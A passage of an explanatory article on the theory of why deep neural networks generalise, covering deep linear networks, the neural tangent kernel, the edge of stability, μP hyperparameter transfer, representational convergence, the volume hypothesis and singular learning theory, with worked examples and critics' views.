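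Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and others become simple when they are infinitely large. Some measurements on real networks follow simple laws. Researchers have worked out how several training settings interact, and networks of different designs often end up alike. Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, interviewed him and his co-author Daniel Kunin in *Learning mechanics*. In the interview, Simon hopes that these pockets of understanding will link up over the next decade or so, but he does not expect an end-to-end theory of the classical kind for a while.

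### A network that learns strong patterns first

Removing the nonlinear steps from a network leaves a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so the network can compute only what one layer could, although it learns differently from one.

The smallest example has one input $x$ and two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $bax$. Suppose the correct output is $sx$, so the product $u = ab$ should become $s$. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

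$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$ gives the same right-hand side, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ always grow at the same rate. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal. (Simon and colleagues compare such conserved quantities to the conservation laws of physics.) With equal weights, $a^2 = b^2 = u$, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u\,(s-u)$$

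The product grows slowly while $u$ is tiny, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches $s$. If it starts at $u_0$, it reaches half of $s$ at time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

Starting from 0.001, the network learns half of a target of 4 by time 1.04 and half of a target of 1 by time 3.45. A network with a single weight $w$ would follow $dw/dt = s - w$, where $s$ is the target, and would get halfway to any target at about time 0.69.

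A larger linear network has to learn many patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The strength of a pattern is how strongly the two vary together in the training data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2014 that each pattern can follow its own copy of the equation for $u$. This requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the patterns. A third pattern, with a strength of 0.1, could stand for noise in the training set:

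| Strength of pattern | Half learned, one layer | Half learned, two layers | Share learned by time 6, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 23.0 | 3% |

By time 6, the one-layer network would have learned over 99 per cent of all three patterns, including the noise, whereas the two-layer network has learned the two strong patterns and hardly any of the noise. Researchers can calculate this implicit bias exactly. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, and that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches strengthen the effect. In the example, starting from 0.1 instead of 0.001 shortens the delay between the first two patterns from 2.4 to 0.6.

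For the two-layer network, the order of learning can explain good generalisation only if training stops in time, because by time 60 the network has also learned over 99 per cent of the noise. Yet Zhang and colleagues' networks could generalise even after fitting some wrong labels. The order may still matter in such cases if many different solutions fit the data, because a network that adds patterns one at a time can then fit the data perfectly before it adds unnecessary ones. Whether that happens depends on the data and can't be determined from the equation for $u$.

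### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear steps and simplify the effect of the parameters. If the parameters stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the output changes almost in proportion to them:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Suppose the output for a training input $x'$ is too low by $e$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error moves the parameters by $\eta\,e\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. The output for any other input $x$ then changes by $\eta\,e\,K(x,x')$, where

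$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which measures how much a correction at $x'$ affects the output at $x$. For example, the function $f(x) = wx+b$ has the gradient $(x, 1)$ with respect to $(w, b)$, so its kernel is $xx'+1$. If the output at $x' = 2$ is too low by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the training step raises $w$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.1. The output at $x = 3$ then rises by 0.7, which is 0.1 times $(3\times2+1)$.

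As long as the kernel stays fixed, training with small steps on the squared error has a known end point. For a network whose outputs start at zero, it is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

with the numbers $c_i$ chosen to fit the training labels. This is kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning. The network's design determines the kernel, so theorists can calculate which functions the network learns from few examples. If they also know the structure of the inputs, they can accurately predict its average test error. In this special case the generalisation question has an answer, and the answer also reproduces double descent.

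Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel stays fixed in infinitely wide networks if the weights shrink with width in the usual way. For example, suppose a network has one hidden layer of $N$ units, and its output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 units the divisor is 100, so the output can rise by 1 if each unit's contribution rises by only 0.01. Each unit has to change less as the network gets wider, and in the limit the hidden layer keeps the random features it started with. Researchers call this lazy training.

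Dividing by $N$ instead produces a very different limit. Each contribution now has to rise by 1 to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is. The hidden units must therefore adapt to the data, which is called feature learning. Researchers call this kind of training rich, and it is much harder to analyse than lazy training.

A finite network can show both behaviours. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the small network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Inspecting the hidden units would show what the network had learned in the first case, but little more than the random numbers that training started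 from in the second. Generalisation is easiest to calculate in the second setting, but the hidden layer can be less informative there.

Lazy networks often need more training examples than real networks. If the correct output depends on only one direction in an input with thousands of dimensions, a rich network can find and amplify that direction, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Theorists have proved that rich networks can learn such tasks from fewer examples than kernel methods. The lazy limit may still describe part of current practice, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) changes it almost linearly.

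Many theorists treat practical networks as approximations to infinite ones. In the Imbue interview, Simon compares them to the meshes that engineers use to calculate how a metal beam bends. A finer mesh gives a more accurate result, and larger networks might tend to perform better for the same reason. He and his co-authors call this the discretization hypothesis and say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute it. They concede that nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. The right infinite limit is also sometimes unclear. In very deep networks, researchers can divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number, and transformers trained in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions.

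### The edge of stability

Other parts of learning mechanics began with measurements. One concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). In a simple valley with the loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, the curvature is $\lambda$ and each step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta^{(t)}$$

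Gradient descent approaches the bottom of the valley only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step lands on the other side of the valley, nine-tenths as far from the bottom as before. At 21, the distance grows by a tenth with each step, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as large.

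Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training can continue at this threshold, where engineers might expect it to fail. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. At each learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose during training until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value. They called this the edge of stability.

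Classical optimisation theory explains the threshold but not why training can continue there without diverging. Alex Damian and colleagues later traced this to the way the curvature varies from place to place. The loss $\frac{1}{2}\phi\theta^2$ is a toy version with two parameters, in which $\phi$ is the curvature of the valley that $\theta$ crosses. The gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $\theta^2/2$, so every step lowers the curvature by $\eta\theta^2/2$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 21, a swing of size 1 lowers the curvature by only 0.05. If the swings grow to size 5, one step lowers it by 1.25, to below the threshold of 20, and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, something also keeps pushing the sharpness up, so it hovers near the threshold. Theorists have proved that this upward push occurs in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation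 for realistic ones.

The learning rate therefore affects more than the speed of training. A rate of 0.1 holds the sharpness near 20 and a rate of 0.01 allows about 200, so the two can lead to different networks. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that a smooth path with a penalty on curvature closely matches the whole course of training for several optimisers. This is a detailed, quantitative account of one implicit bias in realistic networks, but it covers only training on the full dataset at every step. Simon says in the interview that the plateau appears less cleanly with small batches, which engineers normally use.

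It is also unclear how much the curvature matters for generalisation, since sharpness measures have predicted generalisation well in some experiments and badly in others. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, a researcher who works on such questions is confident about what common optimisers do to quantities like sharpness, but does not see how this explains why networks generalise. The researcher suspects that flatness, meaning low sharpness, merely accompanies some more fundamental property of good solutions. If so, we can learn much more about gradient descent from the edge of stability than about performance on new examples.

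Researchers have found other regularities by measurement. At the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden layer tends to place all images of a class close to a single point, and the points for different classes lie equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises a standard classification loss when training includes slight weight decay. The best-known regularities are scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it.

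### Settings that carry over to larger models

The theory of infinite width has had its clearest practical success in choosing hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers fix before training. Trying many learning rates on a large model is too expensive, so engineers would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. This works poorly with the standard way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

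A rough calculation shows why. The optimiser Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. A hidden unit that adds up $N$ inputs of size 1 can therefore change by about $N\eta$ in one step, if the changes to its weights all push its value in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 for 256 inputs and 4.1 for 4,096. The change in the 4,096-input unit may be far too large, and dividing that unit's learning rate by 16 brings it back to about 0.26.

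Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for every layer. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width $N$, for example $\eta = \eta_0 N^c$, and asked which powers keep training useful as $N$ goes to infinity. Every choice for which training neither diverges nor stalls leads to one of two kinds of limit, which correspond to lazy and rich training. The choice that preserves feature learning is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. With Adam, it makes the learning rate of the hidden layers proportional to $1/N$, which agrees with the rough calculation.

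Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 on transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. With the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. With μP it stayed nearly constant, so a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also worked for a wide one. Simon says in the interview that engineers used the method heavily around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling up models.

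This success supports the rich limit as a description of wide networks, since the theory produced a rule that worked on models too large to analyse directly. However, the proof applies only as the width goes to infinity, and it does not establish how wide a model has to be before its best settings stop changing. The evidence that they settle quickly enough to be useful is largely experimental, and theorists have only begun to explain why they do. μP can help engineers reach a low loss with less compute, but it does not explain what a model computes or why it does well on new text.

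### Do different networks learn the same thing?

If networks of different designs learned the same internal representations, a theory of one might apply to all of them. Some evidence that they do comes from image generators, which turn random noise into pictures. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which transformers and convolutional networks produced nearly identical images from the same noise, so they had evidently learned almost the same function.

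In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the resemblance extends to networks' internal representations, even when one network has seen only images and the other only text. They compared how vision models represent photographs with how language models represent the captions, and found that better language models resembled the vision models more. They suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see reflect a deeper reality.

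Comparing two networks' representations is difficult because the lists of numbers have different lengths and their entries do not correspond. One common measure, linear CKA, measures how closely the pattern of similarities among all the examples matches between the networks. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, measures how much each photograph's ten closest neighbours in the first network overlap with the closest neighbours of its caption in the second. The two measures can give different results because two networks could both place a dog picture close to other dog pictures but place dogs at different distances from aeroplanes.

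Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. With $n$ examples and two sets of independent random numbers of width $d$, linear CKA comes out at about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

instead of zero. For 1,024 examples, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Real representations are less random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. The expected overlap of ten nearest neighbours is only $10/1023$, or about 1 per cent, whatever the width.

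Depth adds a second distortion, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and recalculated the score each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. For the reported best match, they applied the same shuffle to all layers and took the best match again.

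They applied the correction to 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original study. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic rise with model size. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which examples are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. A test with video models gave the same pattern.

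Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since networks that shared their whole geometry would also share their neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) then varied how strict the comparison was. As the test demanded closer matches in the similarity of each pair of examples, the corrected agreement and its dependence on model capacity both fell substantially. The remaining agreement is real but weaker than a single shared picture of the world. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. A theory could still try to explain why networks come to agree on neighbours. Even full agreement would not make the networks less opaque, because two networks can represent the same things in a form that nobody can read.

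### The sceptics' case

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, praises the clarity of Simon and colleagues' argument but doubts its conclusion. The reviewer thinks they argue more convincingly that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, most of the work explains facts already known from experiments. The reviewer considers μP the notable exception, but adds that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from toy models. Deep learning engineers also told the reviewer that these theories had not helped them in practice with large language models.

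The complaint that the theory explains facts already known applies well to the edge of stability, because researchers measured the plateau first and worked out the mechanism afterwards. It applies less well to μP, because researchers used theory to derive how to scale the settings and then confirmed by experiment that they carried over. A toy model can give the same rules, but this is also a weak objection, since Simon and colleagues regard simple models as one of the main ways to build a theory.

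The reviewer also calls learning mechanics "far less ambitious" than the more ambitious forms of mechanistic interpretability. It offers no hope of identifying the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network. In a later discussion, the reviewer added that academics had responded to the failure of classical learning theory by lowering their ambitions so far that the result was uninteresting.

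This is a fair objection to the claim that learning mechanics will be *the* scientific theory of deep learning. It matters less if the aim is to explain generalisation, because a theory can explain why training tends to produce good networks without decoding any of them. Simon and colleagues similarly compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of model behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. Biologists rely on physics even though it does not explain what a particular animal's liver does.

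A few days after the review, the reviewer partly retreated, mainly on whether the field makes progress. The reviewer had thought of μP as largely one brilliant researcher's achievement, but further reading showed that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through wide networks. Researchers in at least one tradition had therefore built on earlier results and made predictions that experiments later confirmed. The reviewer still thought the field was far from establishing a theory that explains why gradient descent generalises or which features it learns. The work on infinite width also did not answer the puzzles that Zhang and colleagues and Nagarajan and Kolter had raised.

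Other sceptics think theorists are studying the wrong thing. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader argued that sophisticated theories of learning have explained so little about the best language models because the important structure lies in the data. No learner can generalise on arbitrary data, so success must depend on something that real tasks have in common. The reviewer replied that success must depend equally on the learner's inductive bias, and saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary and include the structure of data in their programme. A more sceptical view appears in the blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, whose author strongly suspects that a full theory of deep learning does not exist.

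Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that decades of effort have failed by arguing that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that far more people are working on the problem. They accept that a first-principles theory of large language models will take considerable time, but expect theories of individual parts to be useful sooner, as μP has been. Some people doubt that theory is worth the effort if AI systems will soon work it out themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that human experts will probably stay involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI need a theory they can follow. The reviewer found this reply the weakest, mainly because it assumes that present theory is already useful.

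### What the theory would still have to explain

Simon and colleagues list ten open questions that they expect researchers to answer within a decade. One is whether gradient descent is biased towards functions that are simple in some precise sense. Wilson's account of generalisation depends on such a bias, and theorists can write it down for two-layer linear networks. For realistic networks, nobody knows whether simplicity should be measured by the length of the shortest program, the size of the weights or something else.

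Another goal is to find networks that theorists can solve even though they are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters. Deep linear networks are nonlinear in their parameters but compute only linear functions of their inputs. Lazy networks compute nonlinear functions, but their features stay nearly fixed during training. The known solvable networks with both kinds of nonlinearity cover special cases, such as two-layer networks trained on artificially simple data. Simon and colleagues also want a description of natural images and text that is simple enough to use in calculations but still includes the structure networks learn from.

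The question most closely related to opacity is what a feature is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, and that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. At present, researchers agree only that feature learning requires the hidden activity for a given input to change during training. This criterion distinguishes rich networks from lazy ones, but it does not identify any features.

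Scaling laws offer a stricter test of a theory of training. Researchers can measure how quickly a model's loss falls as they add parameters or data, but the rate seems to depend on the data and perhaps also on the network's design and the optimiser. A theory would have to account for all of these at least roughly to predict the rate before anyone trained the models, and no existing theory can do so reliably in realistic settings.

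## Is it the network, gradient descent or the data that makes training find general solutions?

The network's design, the training procedure and the data could each explain why training finds a function that works on new cases. Some researchers credit the design, because they think simple functions take up so much of the space of possible weights that even a random search would find one. Others credit gradient descent, which tends towards particular solutions among the many that fit the training data. The data must matter too, because a preference for some functions only helps if it suits real images and text.

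### Simple functions take up more room

A single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, already shows the effect of the design. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If we draw the two weights and the bias at random between −1 and 1, the neuron computes some functions much more often than others:

| Function | Share of random draws |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.1% |
| Always 1 | 27.1% |
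| Copy the first input | 4.2% |
| 1 if at least one input is 1 | 4.2% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 if the inputs differ | 0% |

If the 16 possible functions were equally likely, each would have a share of 6.25 per cent. If the training set contains the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 0, the neuron can compute four functions that fit. But if we keep drawing weights until they fit, the result is "always 0" in 72 per cent of cases, even though the search itself is not biased towards that function.

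In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported the same kind of imbalance in larger networks. According to *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), later experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggest that this imbalance accounts for a significant part of the inductive bias of networks trained by gradient descent. Joar Skalse, who worked on some of these experiments, writes in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that a random draw of the weights produces a function $f$ with a probability of roughly $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. He adds that, to a first approximation, gradient descent behaves like a random draw from the weights that fit the training data. He argues that changing a network's design often has a large effect on generalisation, while changing the optimiser usually has a smaller one.

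A random search for weights that fit the training data will probably find a good solution if good solutions are much more common than bad ones that also fit, even if both are rare. Suppose functions that are always right take up one part in $2^{100}$ of the weight space, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. A network with an error rate of at least 10 per cent has at most a $0.9^n$ chance of fitting $n$ independent examples, so on average the bad networks that fit take up at most $0.9^n$ of the space. With 500 examples that limit is about $10^{-23}$, and bad networks could still greatly outnumber good ones. With 1,000 examples it is about $2\times10^{-46}$, so a random draw that fits will almost certainly be a good one. The calculation is close to the countable hypothesis bound, with a function's share of the weight space as $P(h)$.

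In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that real networks generalise because, among the weights with a low training loss, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't. Gradient descent would then find good solutions simply because they fill most of the low-loss volume.

### What gradient descent prefers

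Gradient descent can itself favour some solutions over others. The best-known proof concerns a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, on data that it can separate perfectly. Training minimises the logistic loss, which is the sum of $\ln(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i})$ over the examples, with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but the predictions depend only on the direction of $w$.

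In a small example, the points (3, 0) and (1, 1) have the label +1, and their mirror images (−3, 0) and (−1, −1) have the label −1. If the weights start at zero, every point has equal influence, and the first step goes in the direction (4, 1). As the weights grow, the influence of a point shrinks roughly as $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. At $w = (4, 1)$ the exponent is −12 for the first point and −5 for the second, so the second has about 1,000 times as much influence. The weights therefore turn towards (1, 1). This direction puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest point, at a distance of 1.41, compared with 1.21 for the direction (4, 1).

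Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches this maximum-margin solution on any separable data, but very slowly. The difference in direction shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the difference left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The result also depends on the loss. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites work showing that gradient descent favours large margins with the logistic loss but small weights with the squared loss.

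Such proofs are hard to extend to practical networks. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out that most cover one kind of network and give little insight into others, and that many assume training converges without proving it. The maximum-margin theorem also holds whether or not the labels make sense. A linear classifier with enough inputs can separate randomly labelled examples, and gradient descent will still find the widest margin, but the classifier will be useless on new examples.

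Another proposal is that training favours flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. The edge of stability is one reason to expect this, because a large learning rate prevents training from settling where the curvature is high. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the link between flat minima and better generalisation seems fairly robust in both experiments and theory, and has inspired optimisers that search for flat minima.

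However, a sharp solution can generalise as well as a flat one. The function $abx$ is the same for $a = b = 1$ as for $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, so these two solutions generalise equally well. If the correct output is $x$, the sharpness of the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$ at these solutions is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second.

Even a reliable link between flatness and generalisation wouldn't prove that gradient descent is the reason training finds general solutions. If one region of low loss is 10 per cent wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about $2\times10^{41}$ times as large, so even a random search would almost always end up in the flatter region.

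### Drawing networks at random

Chiang and colleagues separated the effect of the network from that of gradient descent by finding solutions without gradient descent. They drew all the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified every training image correctly. The networks had to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. LeNet had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training images and still get every test image wrong. Even so, the random networks and those trained by gradient descent had very similar test accuracy. On the digits, the random networks also did much better than linear models.

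According to the slides for a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the researchers rescaled each layer's weights before measuring the loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. They rescaled the weights because a network that already classifies its training images correctly can reduce its loss just by making its weights larger. Without this matching, gradient descent would have done much better, because most of the random networks that fitted the images had higher losses, and networks with lower losses did better on new images even though all of them had perfect training accuracy. So gradient descent may have no useful preference among networks with the same loss, but it still helps by reaching a low loss, which random draws rarely do.

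This method only works on tiny training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each image right, independently of the others, fitting 32 images would take about 4 billion attempts on average, and fitting 100 would take about $10^{30}$. A bias towards simple functions can improve these odds, but not enough to make guessing practical. In the earlier example with 1,000 training images, almost every random fit was good, but finding one could take around $2^{100}$ attempts. The volume hypothesis could therefore be true for ordinary training sets even if nobody could confirm it by guessing.

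Chiang and colleagues also trained networks on 100 to 1,000 images in ten classes using pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search, which tries random changes to the best network found so far. Both methods generalised about as well as gradient descent, which shows that good generalisation on a few hundred images doesn't require gradients. But both reduce the training loss step by step, so they don't sample networks in proportion to volume. As Chiang and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments therefore don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

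### Wider and deeper networks

Chiang and colleagues also found that random networks did better as they got wider, which would help to explain why large networks work so well. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein, who also used small training sets, found instead that greater width improved only the networks trained by gradient descent. Extra layers made trained and random networks worse in a similar way. Peleg and Hein concluded that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent and the harm from depth comes from the network's design.

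The results may conflict partly because the researchers compared different networks. Random networks accepted only for classifying the training images correctly will mostly have relatively high losses, and Chiang and colleagues found that such networks do worse. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko also describe the experimental results on the hypothesis as seemingly contradictory in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026).

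*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines the same question in a setting that allows proofs, which is recovering a matrix from a limited number of measurements, such as a 5 by 5 matrix from 15 measurements. The model's guess at the matrix is the product of several weight matrices. Random search draws the weights at random and keeps the draws whose product agrees with the measurements. The paper proves that this search fails as the weight matrices get wider but succeeds as their number increases.

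This follows from how products of random matrices behave. With two wide factors, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and different entries are almost independent. The 15 measurements then give almost no information about the rest of the matrix, so random search can only guess it. With many factors, one direction dominates, so the product is close to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. A rank-one matrix of this size has only nine free numbers, so 15 suitable measurements can determine it. If the true matrix also has rank one, most draws that fit the measurements will be nearly right.

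This agrees with Peleg and Hein that greater width alone doesn't help random search. It seems to disagree with them about depth, but a preference for rank-one matrices only helps when the solution is close to rank one, so it may not help with photographs of frogs and lorries.

### A guarantee for random networks

Madhow and Wang proved in October 2026 that random search can also work with more realistic networks. They consider networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose hidden units replace negative values with zero. The imaginary learner draws one set of weights uniformly from all those within a fixed range that fit the training data to a small tolerance. If a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the right answers, then with high probability the random network's error rate is at most about

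$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here an error means a prediction that misses the correct value by more than the tolerance.

If the large network has 1,000 units in each of ten layers and the small network has ten units in each of two layers, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The bound therefore depends on the size of the smallest good explanation as well as the size of the network that contains it, and the learner doesn't have to know that explanation.

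The proof embeds the small network in the large one. If 10 of the 1,000 units in a layer compute the result and the other 990 always output zero, the weights leading out of the 990 can have any value without changing the network's output. Between two such layers there are about a million weights and biases, and only about 11,000 of them have to lie in narrow ranges, to copy the small network and keep the spare units switched off. One small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones. As in the calculation with $0.9^n$, the volume of bad networks that fit shrinks as the training set grows, until the volume of good ones is much larger.

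Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. The proof shows that a small addition to the hidden network could fit them with narrow spikes at the affected inputs. But if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound levels off at about $W\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a width of 1,000 and 1 per cent wrong labels, the bound is 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a constant share of wrong labels, the guarantee also holds only over a range of training-set sizes and eventually gets worse as $n$ increases.

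The results on width are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Effect of greater width | Effect of greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, small image sets | Random networks improve | |
| Peleg and Hein, small image sets | Gradient descent improves, random networks don't | Both get worse |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, matrices | Random search fails in the limit | Random search succeeds in the limit |
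| Madhow and Wang, proof for general networks | Guarantee gets weaker | Guarantee gets weaker |

The two theoretical results are compatible, because random search can fail when width grows and the number of measurements stays fixed, yet succeed when there is enough data for the width. Neither result explains why making a network wider often improves it in practice. Madhow and Wang's proof shows that good generalisation need not depend on a clever optimiser, but they include no experiments in the main paper and acknowledge that nobody could use their learning rule.

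The image experiments don't settle what happens with ordinary amounts of data. With 32 images, a network can do well by picking up a broad difference between two classes, such as the amount of ink in two digits. With 50,000 images in ten classes, it has to learn much finer distinctions, and the solutions that capture them may make up a far smaller share of the possible weight settings. Gradient descent could therefore matter a great deal with the larger dataset even if it matters little with 32 images.

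### The part that data play

No preference among functions is good for every task. Suppose a 20-bit string is labelled by whether its number of 1s is odd. The rule is short, but changing any single bit reverses the label. A learner that expects similar inputs to have the same label will be wrong whenever it relies on training examples that differ from the input by one bit. The same expectation works better for photographs, because making a picture of a cat slightly brighter doesn't change its label.

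Random labels, like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, contain no pattern for any preference to match. Any full explanation must therefore include the data, but this alone doesn't show whether the preference that matches patterns in real data comes from the network or from gradient descent.

The amount of data also affects which solutions occupy the largest regions of parameter space. A network trained on a large dataset usually generalises better than one trained on a small part of it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) tries to explain why training on the small part never finds the better network, even though that network would fit it too. The paper proposes that the better network lies in a small, sharp minimum of the loss on the small dataset, while worse networks occupy much larger regions. Adding data changes the loss so that the better network's region becomes large compared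 with the others. On this account, training will probably find the flattest solution for a given training set, even though that isn't always the best one available.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes the idea of volume more precise. For example, the model $y = abx$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$. If the true answer is always zero, the loss is proportional to $(ab)^2$, so every point with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is a perfect solution. These points form two lines that cross at the origin, which is a singularity, where the set of solutions has no single direction.

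If $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, the area of weights with $(ab)^2$ below a small tolerance $\epsilon$ is

$$V(\epsilon) = 4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

For comparison, suppose a model with two weights has the loss $a^2+b^2$, which is zero only at $a=b=0$. The weights with loss below the tolerance $\epsilon$ then form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Share of weights, loss $(ab)^2$ | Share of weights, loss $a^2+b^2$ |
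|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.008% |
| 0.000001 | 0.8% | 0.00008% |

In general, the volume shrinks approximately as $\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon})^{m-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is its multiplicity. For $y = abx$, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. For the ordinary model, $\lambda = 1$, half the number of weights, and $m = 1$. A comment under beren's post *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes much of singular learning theory as an analysis of how this volume changes with the tolerance.

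The theory applies to a Bayesian learner, which starts with probabilities for all possible weights and updates them according to how well each setting predicts the training data. The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the total that the region receives in this update, before the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For $n$ examples it is approximately

$$F_n \approx nL_n + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

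where $L_n$ is the average loss of the best solution in the region. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. A standard formula in statistics, the Bayesian information criterion, has half the number of parameters in place of $\lambda$ and no last term.

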